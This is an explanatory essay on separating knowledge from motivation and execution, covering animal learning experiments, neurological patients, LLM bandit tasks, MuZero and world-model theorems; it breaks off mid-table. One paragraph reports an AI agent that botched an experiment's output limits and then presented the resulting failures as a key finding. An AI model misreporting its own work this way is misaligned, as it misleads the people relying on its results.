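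Taking away a reward can change an animal's motivation as much as adding one, so an unrewarded trial is also not a neutral measure of what the animal knows. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves, describes how expert rats trained to run for water ran faster when the water was missing, which psychologists called a frustration effect.

### Switching off part of the brain

If learning and performance are different processes, it should be possible to interfere with learning and then test the animal under normal conditions. Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with the two-tone task in *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*. They used light to silence the auditory cortex, which processes sound, on 90% of rewarded trials, and left it working on the other 10% and on all unrewarded test trials. Eight mice had cells that responded to the light, and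 eight control mice received the light with no effect on their cells.

In the unrewarded tests, the first group distinguished the tones less well than the controls. Their auditory cortex was working normally at the time, so the mice must have learned less on the earlier trials. On the rewarded trials without silencing, they licked about as often as the controls after the target tone but more often after the foil. They seem to have wanted the water but known less well when it was available. But their responses also differed in speed and vigour, so their motivation may have changed somewhat too.

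Silencing the visual cortex in the same way did not harm performance, so the light wasn't simply distracting the mice. The researchers also trained four other mice normally and silenced the auditory cortex only after the mice had become experts. This did not affect their performance, because by then other parts of the brain could do the task.

Drieu and colleagues also recorded thousands of cells in the auditory cortex of mice that were learning. One group of cells began to signal an expected reward within tens of trials, and silencing the cortex during that signal impaired rapid learning. A separate group controlled the suppression of licking and drove the slower improvement in performance. This is evidence of two partly separate mechanisms, one for learning which tone is rewarded and one for learning to hold back. It doesn't show that the brain stores a world model in one place and goals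 in another.

### Mice without dopamine

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is important for pursuing rewards, but researchers have long argued about whether it is also necessary for learning about them. Mice genetically unable to make dopamine will starve beside a pile of food. A dose of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, makes them move and eat for a few hours. Caffeine also makes them move and eat, but it does not restore their dopamine.

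Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, tested these mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On caffeine, the mice chose an arm at random, although they ate the food if they found it. When the researchers later gave them L-dopa, the mice preferred the correct arm on the first day, so they had already learned where the food was during the sessions in which they seemed to be guessing.

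*Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, emphasises that these brains contained no dopamine at the time of learning. The mice could learn about the food and apparently still liked it, since they ate it readily, but they didn't go looking for it. An observer who scored only their choices while on caffeine would have concluded that they knew nothing about the maze.

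The result did not carry over to a different task. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006), ten of these mice first learned, while on L-dopa, to press either of two levers for food. Then only one lever, marked by blinking lights, worked. Over the next 12 sessions, the five mice given L-dopa learned to prefer that lever, while the five given caffeine developed no preference.

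All ten then had L-dopa for another 12 sessions. If the caffeine group had known which lever worked, it should have preferred that lever immediately, as in the maze. But it improved gradually, as beginners do. It improved faster than the first group had, so it may have learned something earlier, but most of the learning seems to have come after dopamine returned.

A lack of motivation may have prevented the learning. After pressing the working lever, mice on caffeine wandered around before they found the pellet, and this delay grew over the 12 sessions. Mice on L-dopa fetched the pellet within about five seconds. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the delay may have been too long for the caffeine group to connect the lever with the food. So when a test finds that an animal knows little about how to get food, the cause may be weak motivation weeks earlier.

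Extra dopamine has roughly the opposite effect on motivation. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. According to Robinson and colleagues, these mice left the start of a runway sooner and paused less on the way to a sweet reward, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra pleasure.

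### Changing what the food is worth

Dopamine affects the pursuit of many things at once. In outcome devaluation, the standard test of whether an action is goal-directed or habitual, experimenters make one particular outcome less attractive and then check whether the animal does less of the action that used to produce it.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type for free. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came out, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

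The design controls for what the rats knew in two ways. Both groups had acquired a similarly strong aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. And because the lever produced no food during the test, the rats couldn't learn anything new about what pressing did. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that pressing the lever produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant. The habitual runner would have kept pressing, because all it has learned is to press when it sees the lever.

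Devaluation lowers the value of food to a real animal, as overeating did for the animal in the T-shaped maze. The lever's effect stays the same, and the examiner checks whether the animal's policy changes.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises experiments, beginning with Adams's, in which rats responded to devaluation after moderate training but kept pressing after extended training. Researchers still use the devaluation test, often in a gentler form. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse spent 45 minutes before the test filling up on a flavoured drink. On one day the drink was the flavour the mouse had worked for, and on another it was a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

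Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in people simply by extending training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, in experiments between 2011 and 2016. Even when people keep responding after devaluation, the devaluation may not have worked, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues showed in an experiment with money.

Devaluation can also fail because the animal doesn't yet know that the food has become unpleasant. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar and then received an injection that made them ill. After one pairing of sugar with illness, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. The illness had changed how the sugar would taste to them, but they had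 to taste it to find out. However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats reduced their responses without a second taste.

Balleine and colleagues explained the disagreement by how close each action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats received the injection immediately and half six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, a second taste of the sugar was enough to reduce the first action.

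An examiner who recorded only the first action would have concluded that these rats were acting from habit, when they had simply not learned the sugar's new value. Devaluation therefore leaves an animal's knowledge of what its actions produce intact, but it works as a test only if the animal also learns the outcome's new value. A drop in responding also needs careful interpretation. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a simpler process, in which signals close to the food lose their attraction, rather than to the rat's reasoning about the consequences of pressing.

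### Patients who start nothing on their own

Some people with brain damage seem to lose the impulse to act but not the ability. The neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois called this auto-activation deficit in a 2001 review. It follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures include major targets of dopamine. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking about nothing. But they respond normally when someone asks them a question or gives them a task, and many score near normal on intelligence tests.

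An intelligence test can't detect this problem because the examiner supplies the goal and starts the task, so the patient only has to continue it. The prompt also supplies the goal when researchers measure goal-directedness in language models.

Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested the condition more directly in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). They compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. The two groups did equally well at squeezing a handgrip as hard as the experimenters told them to. Their skin also reacted in the same way to seeing different sums of money, so both groups seemed to register its value. But when a harder squeeze earned more of the money on offer, only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums.

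This is close to what happened to the mice in the maze, but the researchers tested the mice's knowledge after restoring their dopamine, so they observed the same animals with and without it. Most patients have no test results from before the damage, so a "near normal" score may conceal a loss.

### The man who could not choose a restaurant

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as EVR, who was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour, along with part of the underside and lower middle of both frontal lobes. Afterwards, he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt after entering a business with an unsuitable partner, and divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and atmosphere and driving past each one to see how busy it was.

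EVR had trouble choosing, an ability that lies somewhere between having a world model and having the will to act. He had no obvious lack of knowledge. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him later, he could think of several ways to handle a social problem and foresee the results of each. He also worked hard at comparing restaurants, so he is a poor example of someone who knows what to do and doesn't try.

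EVR's high IQ scores may also overstate his ability to work out what to do in a new situation. Standard IQ tests include a lot of vocabulary and general knowledge, which survive many kinds of brain damage. John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie (1995) studied three other patients with frontal damage who had high scores on standard IQ tests. These patients scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

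### Forgetting to follow a rule one remembers

In *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996), Duncan and colleagues questioned whether intelligence tests can leave out goal pursuit at all. They studied goal neglect, in which a person disregards part of a task despite understanding it. Participants watched pairs of letters and digits flash side by side, and read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left.

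Some participants ignored the sign and kept reading from the same side, even though they could still explain the rule when the experimenters asked.

Neglect was common among people with low fluid intelligence scores, rare among people with high ones, and more frequent after damage to the frontal lobes. Duncan and colleagues proposed that fluid intelligence largely reflects the process that keeps goals active and lets them control behaviour. If so, a test of pure reasoning and a test of sticking to a goal may measure much of the same thing.

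The correlation doesn't show that weak control of goals causes low scores. People with lower fluid intelligence may instead neglect the rule because they form a poorer picture of a complicated task, and the plus and minus signs are easy to leave out of it. In 2008, Duncan's group found that neglect depended on how complicated the whole set of instructions was, even when participants didn't need some of them on the trial in question. This suggests that part of the problem lies in how people represent the task. The participants could still recite the rule, so they hadn't simply forgotten it, and nothing suggests that they didn't want to do well.

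### How much does effort change an IQ score?

If motivation strongly affects IQ tests, even an ordinary score partly measures effort. In *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2011) pooled experiments that randomly offered some participants a reward for doing well. Across 46 samples with 2,008 participants, incentives raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The effect was larger for people with lower starting scores.

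The same paper looked at 251 adolescent boys. Observers had rated the boys' motivation from short videos of their tests. The boys' IQ scores predicted how they did in later life, but less strongly after the researchers adjusted for motivation, especially for outcomes outside education.

Critics have found that the pooled experiments include work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to charges over false reports of his research on drugs. The charges did not concern his experiments with incentives, but those are also unsafe to rely on. Because they reported large effects, the average of 0.64 is probably too high and needs recalculating without his data.

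In several studies of healthy adult volunteers, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac came to a very different conclusion, which they published in 2022 as *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way*. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because people who volunteer for a test are probably already trying, and an incentive can't add much to their effort. Many of the older experiments tested children, some of whom may have had little reason to care.

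How much effort changes an IQ score depends on the person. For a cooperative adult, the effect is probably small, and the score is a fair measure of what the person can do. For a bored child, the effect could be much larger. A patient with auto-activation deficit may be motivated only by the examiner's questions.

### Which of these dissociations go both ways?

In these cases, knowledge without pursuit is easier to find than pursuit without knowledge, partly because researchers were looking for it. Finding only one of the two is weaker evidence that knowledge and pursuit are separate than finding both would be. If motivation were more fragile than knowledge, many kinds of damage would affect motivation first, even if both depended on the same process.

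Experiments on animals suggest that knowledge and motivation can each be reduced without the other. The mice without dopamine still knew the maze but lost the drive to use that knowledge. The mice in Drieu and colleagues' experiment kept licking for water but knew less about when to expect it. A mouse in its first 500 trials is a simpler example, since it licks eagerly but has hardly any idea which tone leads to water. These results come from different tasks, and the evidence would be stronger if one task showed both effects.

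Devaluation provides half of such an experiment, because it changes the value of the food but not the effect of pressing the lever. The other half would change the effect but not the value, for example by delivering the same food whether or not the rat presses. A rat that responds to both changes is goal-directed by Balleine and Dezfouli's definition, and an experimenter can change its knowledge and its values separately.

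Patients with auto-activation deficit and the patient EVR kept their test scores while their behaviour in daily life deteriorated. None of the human cases shows the opposite pattern, in which understanding is impaired but the pursuit of goals is not. Goal neglect is evidence that the two overlap, because people who neglect a goal also tend to do badly on problems that are new to them.

### What motivation does to comparisons between species

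In Kuchibhotla and colleagues' experiment, the fastest mouse became an expert after 2,187 trials and the slowest after 8,838, about four times as many, when judged by ordinary trials. In unrewarded tests of the same task, the range was only 1,348 to 2,332. Most of the apparent difference in learning was a difference in how the mice behaved when water was available. Similarly, if one species learns a task in 2,000 trials and another needs 4,000, the first may not be the faster learner.

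There are many more differences of this kind between species. A day without food is much harder on a mouse than on a larger animal. One species may like the reward more, fear the apparatus more, or find it harder to hold still. Giving two species the same reward after the same number of hours without food therefore doesn't make them equally motivated.

Making the less successful species hungrier may not help, because too much motivation can hide what an animal knows, as can too little. The rats in Tolman's maze didn't show what they had learned until they had a reward to run for, while the mice with the water tube were so keen to drink that they seemed ignorant. More motivation may therefore improve an animal's performance on one task and worsen it on another.

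The comparative psychologist M. E. Bitterman recommended varying the conditions within each species instead of trying to equate them across species. If a species does badly at every level of hunger and with every reward tested, hunger and reward are unlikely to explain its poor performance. This method takes a lot of work, and it rules out only the factors the experimenter thought to vary.

Success on these tests is also stronger evidence of knowledge than failure is of ignorance. A rat that goes straight to the food after exploring a maze without reward must have learned something about where things are, but a rat that wanders may not know the way or may not care. So these tests can establish a minimum for what a species knows, and a gap between two species' minimums could disappear with a better test. Unrewarded trials are one such test, and Kuchibhotla and colleagues found with them that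 two ferrets, like the mice and rats, knew more than they usually showed. The three species still can't be ranked, because they had different tasks and responded in different ways.

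## Do AI systems know more than they act on, or act better than they know?

The mice without dopamine had learned which arm held the food but still chose an arm at random. Similarly, some language models work out the right choice in writing and then make a different one. Conversely, a program can play a game extremely well even if its model of the game is wrong about most of what a spectator would see.

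### Right calculation, wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 a gambling task. The player faces a row of buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. On each press, the player can choose the button that has paid best so far or try a new one that may pay more.

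A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this well. It scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button, then picks the button with the highest score. In one of the paper's examples, the bonus after n presses is the square root of 1/n. A button that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04, and one that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

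The researchers told the largest model to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did 87% of the time. But it pressed the button with the highest score only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made a "greedy" choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried when the rule recommended another. The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, and it isn't clear whether the 21% covers all presses or only those that followed correct reasoning. Either way, the model acted on its own correct calculation less than a quarter of the time.

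The failures are less varied than they appear from these numbers. Once a player has tried every button, the best one tried is the best overall, and pressing it counts as correct. So every greedy choice must have come while at least one button was untried. In a separate test with ten buttons, the same model tried six or seven on average and had mostly stopped trying new ones after ten presses. A player who never tries the last few buttons repeats the same mistake on every remaining press, so the 58% may reflect a single reluctance to try new buttons, counted many times.

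The experiment separates what a model writes from what it does, but a difference between the two has several possible explanations. The model may give too much weight to the next payout, which would be a shortfall in goal-directedness. It may make a mistake when turning its calculation into a final answer, which would be poor execution. Or the written reasoning may have little influence on the choice, which would make it a poor guide to what the model relied on. The test also provides little evidence about the model's knowledge of the world, because the model got a rule for choosing right, not a prediction of what the buttons would pay.

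When the researchers made the models try every button at the start, the largest model did nearly as well as UCB. It could use the payouts once it had them, so general clumsiness is unlikely to explain its weaker results when it chose for itself. It explored too little, like the block-building models that took too few measurements.

The smallest model had a different fault, which was that it tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when another button in that history had given higher rewards. It did this up to 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. The researchers suspect that the tendency comes from pretraining, in which models learn to continue patterns. The smallest model's behavior resembles habit more than a failure to act on what it knows.

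### What changed with further training

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed buttons, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to higher payouts. Both models' regret fell, where regret is the payout a player loses compared with always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, although it had fallen after the first third of training. When the history contained few repetitions, the model repeated the most common button in 35% of choices, down from 70%. A bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

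The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model and trained the other two. Regret can fall because a model acts on its calculations more often, calculates better, or has picked up a habit of trying new things.

Another of their experiments shows that good choices don't require stated reasoning. They trained one copy of the smallest model on UCB's calculations and choices, and another copy on the choices alone. Both copies did about as well as UCB, but an examiner who relied on written explanations would find plenty of knowledge in the first and none in the second.

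In noughts and crosses, the researchers changed only the information a model received. Against a random opponent, the trained model averaged 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves and 0.45 when it didn't, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. The board was visible in both cases, so the model scored lower partly because it failed to work out which squares were free. This isolates the effect of missing knowledge better than the gambling task does, because the opponent and the goal stayed the same.

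Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the researchers tested only small and medium-sized versions, so none of this is good evidence about the strongest current systems.

### When the model already has the plan

A long task can also come between knowledge and action. In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues set their models, only execution could go wrong. At 99% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no corrections, the chance of completing 100 steps is

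0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time would score almost the same on a one-step test. On tasks that require a hundred correct steps, the first would fail nearly two-thirds of the time and the second about a tenth of the time, assuming errors are independent.

The same calculation gives the longest task that a system can complete with a given reliability. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* is the required chance of success, the number of steps is about

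ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, but it can manage only about 22 if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Sinha and colleagues think critics of reasoning models have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. In one well-known set of puzzles, the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, so they evidently had the plan.

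Real models do worse than the formula predicts, and an experiment with invented histories helps explain why. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They counted the turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and larger models were no less vulnerable.

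The model, the numbers and the instructions were the same throughout, so a fixed lack of skill can't explain the extra errors. The researchers suggest that pretraining is responsible, because after a long run of wrong sums another wrong sum is a likely continuation. If they are right, some apparent failures of execution happen because the model continues a pattern instead of doing the task, which is closer to a failure of goal-directedness. The study separates execution skill very well from knowledge and planning, but not fully from goal-directedness.

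### Better predictions, worse choices

Engineers often build an agent from a world model, which they train to predict accurately, and a planner, which uses the model to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nathan Lambert and colleagues pointed out that improving the predictions doesn't always improve the agent. They called this objective mismatch, because the model is trained for accuracy while the user wants good decisions. In one experiment, they altered a model of a cart balancing a pole so that a planner using the model balanced the pole much less well, even though the model's predictions were about as accurate as before.

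A small change to the maze shows how this can happen. The food is still on the left with probability 0.8, but a lamp now lights up after each turn. Its colour does not depend on the food. The lamp is red with probability 0.9 after a left turn and 0.1 after a right turn, and is otherwise green.

Two agents have different models of this maze. Agent A has the right odds for the food but has the lamp's colours reversed. Agent B is right about the lamp but thinks the food is on the left with probability 0.45. Each agent plans perfectly with its model.

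| | Perfect model | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average log score on food, in bits | −0.72 | −0.72 | −1.09 |
| Average log score on the lamp, in bits | −0.47 | −3.00 | −0.47 |
| Total | −1.19 | −3.73 | −1.56 |
| Turn it chooses to get food | Left | Left | Right |
| Chance of finding food | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a red lamp, if that becomes the goal | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Agent B predicts much better than Agent A but finds food only a quarter as often. Agent A does worse on the lamp than someone who knows nothing and gives each colour a probability of one half, which would score −1. It still plays perfectly when only food counts. An engineer who chose between the two models by their total log score would pick Agent B, which is the wrong model for an animal that wants food.

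Agent A's wrong beliefs about the lamp matter in the last row, where the reward changes to seeing a red lamp. The agent turns right and succeeds only 10% of the time. Those beliefs were harmless before only because earning the earlier reward didn't depend on them.

### When two models are equally good for planning

Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this idea exact in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A planner uses a model to calculate how much a policy is worth in a given situation. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the calculation for one step is

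Σ π(a) × [r(a) + Σ P(s′ | a) × v(s′)]

Here, π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*, r(a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and v(s′) is the value of that state. The inner sum runs over the possible next states and the outer sum over the actions. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if the two produce the same result for every policy in a chosen set and every v in another.

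Agent A's model passes this test if the only v we consider gives 1 to states with food and 0 to the rest. The model and the real maze both give 0.8 for the policy "always turn left" and 0.2 for "always turn right". The lamp doesn't affect the sum because a state with food is worth 1 whatever the lamp's colour. A planner needs only sums of this kind from the model, so it makes the same choices with Agent A's model as with a perfect one.

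The result depends on the chosen sets. If we add a v that assigns 1 to states with a red lamp, the value of turning left is 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in Agent A's model, so the two are no longer equivalent. Each new v rules out more models. If the sets contain every possible v and every policy, only a model with the true transition function is left, because a v that assigns 1 to a single state and 0 to all others reveals that state's probability. Far fewer errors are therefore harmless for an agent with many goals. The theorems in the section on whether capable agents must have world models start from this observation.

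### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games with a model of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the model as three learned functions. The first turns what the program has seen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which moves look promising and how much total reward to expect. MuZero chooses a move by using these functions to search many imagined sequences of moves.

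None of the functions outputs a board or a screen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the developers train the model to predict only what matters for planning, namely rewards, values and improved policies. The hidden state may still contain other details, but the training doesn't require it to. The program still played very well, scoring about 713,000 points in the Atari game Alien, compared with about 6,400 for a human player.

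MuZero's model is limited even in predicting rewards. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) tests how close the model comes to value equivalence and how much it helps to improve the program's policy. The model did poorly when it had to evaluate policies it hadn't seen in training. For example, if a chess program has nearly always answered an opening in the same way, its model may evaluate the usual continuations accurately but be far off when a player answers differently. This limits how much the program can gain by planning, because finding a better policy requires evaluating policies other than its own.

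MuZero's search partly makes up for its model's errors, because it concentrates on moves that the learned policy already favours, and the model is more accurate about these. This is part of the reason the program plays better than one would expect from testing its model on arbitrary moves. Similarly, the taxi models trained on shortest routes navigated well until a detour forced them off the routes they would have chosen.

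An agent's goals influence what it learns about. Chu and colleagues note that an agent's own experience makes its world model more accurate in the situations that matter most for its decisions. This is efficient for the agent, but it makes gaps in the model hard to interpret, because a gap may show only that the agent had no reason to explore those situations.

Later versions of MuZero learn more about their surroundings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes EfficientZero, which adds a penalty for the squared difference between the hidden state the model predicted and the one it computes from what actually happens next. EfficientZero is therefore trained partly on what it will observe, as well as on what that is worth. Stochastic MuZero can handle games of chance such as backgammon. The original MuZero isn't suited to listing several possible results because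 it predicts a single next hidden state for each action.

These findings separate the accuracy of a world model from success at a task, but they don't measure the world model independently of a goal, because value equivalence is defined by rewards. A complete test would also include questions whose answers don't affect the score. The findings also provide little evidence about goal-directedness or execution skill, since MuZero's search always optimizes for reward and a game program carries out the move it selects.

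### Top of the benchmarks but below standard at work

Current AI agents do work that is much harder to break into parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met those standards, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), work by the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

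Epoch grades what the models produce, so its scores don't separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of effort or poor execution. The benchmarks may also leave out abilities that the work requires, because they are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The results therefore don't establish that these models have abilities they don't use at work.

An overall index score can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the two leaders in the earlier round. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A model may therefore do badly on a task because it is weak in that field, even if it uses its abilities fully.

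*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven results on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If it generally failed to apply what it knows, its results would probably have been worse in every field.

Some failures may occur because nobody fully stated the goal. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart cluttered with too much information. It may have lacked the skill to make a simple chart, or it may have treated completeness as the goal.

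Scores for whole jobs can also rise for reasons other than better models. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. But the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Good scaffolding can prevent mistakes in carrying out a task without adding to what the model knows.

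To isolate the cause of a particular failure, an examiner has to return to it and change one thing at a time. In Epoch's earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The examiner could ask Astra, as a separate question, what happens to a long answer under such a limit. If it doesn't know, the problem is in its world model. If it does know, the examiner could have it repeat the experiment with an instruction to find out why any runs failed before drawing conclusions. If it then found the mistake, it had the necessary knowledge and skill the first time and didn't use them. If it looked for the cause and still missed it, the problem would more likely be skill.

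## Must a capable agent have a world model?

MuZero plays well with a model that needn't represent the board. Agent A finds the food in the altered maze even though it gets the lamp's colours backwards. Each has only one kind of task. An agent with more goals needs a more accurate model, and researchers have tried for decades to prove how accurate it must be.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from a short proof that a brain that successfully and efficiently keeps its owner alive must form models of its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

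A heater in a hut illustrates what the theorem does prove. On cold days, the hut reaches 20 degrees with the heater on and 5 with it off. On mild days, it reaches 30 with the heater on and 20 with it off. A regulator that runs the heater only on cold days keeps the hut at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how much they vary.

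Suppose the regulator sometimes left the heater off on cold days. If this changed the temperature, the regulator could make the outcomes more uniform by always choosing whichever action gave the more common temperature. If it didn't, the variation would serve no purpose. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. Its behaviour is a function from states to actions ("cold, on; mild, off"), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

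That is a generous use of the word "model", because nobody could use the function to predict how warm the hut would get if the heater stayed off. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state also qualifies. Judging success by entropy is odd too. In a cave that stays at 5 degrees unless someone heats it, a heater that never comes on counts as a perfect regulator, however cold the people inside are. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models even in their sense, though they consider these regulators unnecessarily complex.

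John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics, and he repaired the theorem in a blog post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. In his version, the agent receives information in two rounds and has to store what it needs from the first before it sees the second.

Suppose an animal watches the maze in the morning and acts in the afternoon. If it will only have to choose an arm, it only needs to remember to go left. But someone might offer it a guaranteed amount of food instead of a run down the left arm. Since the left arm holds a full portion with probability 0.8, the animal should refuse 0.7 of a portion and accept 0.9. To choose correctly for any offer, it has to remember the probability.

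Wentworth proved this for any system in which the later information can pose enough different problems that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. An agent that always makes the best choice, and stores no more than it has to, must then store exactly the probabilities it should assign to the system's states given what it saw. Without the limit on storage, the animal could memorise every trial from the morning and work out the odds in the afternoon.

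Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defended the original idea in another way, by showing that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates. This covers the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. But the result is about how an observer can interpret an agent, and measuring how good the agent's predictions are requires something stronger.

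### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" argued against internal models in robotics. A robot that turns whenever it senses a wall needs no map of the room, because it can always look again. Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from many such loops between sensing and acting. He opposed the assumption in traditional AI that a machine needs an objective model that identifies every object and tracks it over time. A retrospective with the same title recounts Brooks's later remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all.

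A robot can find the wall by looking again, but it can't find out that way what would happen if it pushed the wardrobe. Perception can replace a record of the present state, but not the transition function. A defender of Brooks can reply that the robot doesn't need to predict what the wardrobe will do if it has learned a good reaction to every situation. The question is then whether an agent could react well across a very wide range of goals without having learned the transition function.

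### Asking about probabilities by setting goals

Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent must have a world model in an idealised setting. In that setting, the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition function never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. The T-shaped maze fits this description if the animal returns to the foot after each run.

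The examiner gives the agent a goal and watches what it does. The simplest goals are to take some action now, to be in some state at the next step, or to reach some state eventually. The examiner can combine these into a sequence, such as "fetch the key, then open the door, then return to the start". The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, n, which is three here. The examiner can also join sequences with "or", so that completing any one of them achieves the goal.

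The failure rate, δ, is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 achieves it with probability at least 0.4. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within its failure rate on every goal up to depth n.

To find the probability of food in the left arm, the examiner gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then find food on at most k of its next five left turns, or turn right first and then find food on more than k of its next five left turns. The first turn doesn't count as one of the five. It only signals which option the agent has chosen, so the agent must commit before it sees any results.

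The examiner repeats the question with different values of k. If the probability of food on the left is 0.8, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes in five | More than k successes in five | Best opening turn |
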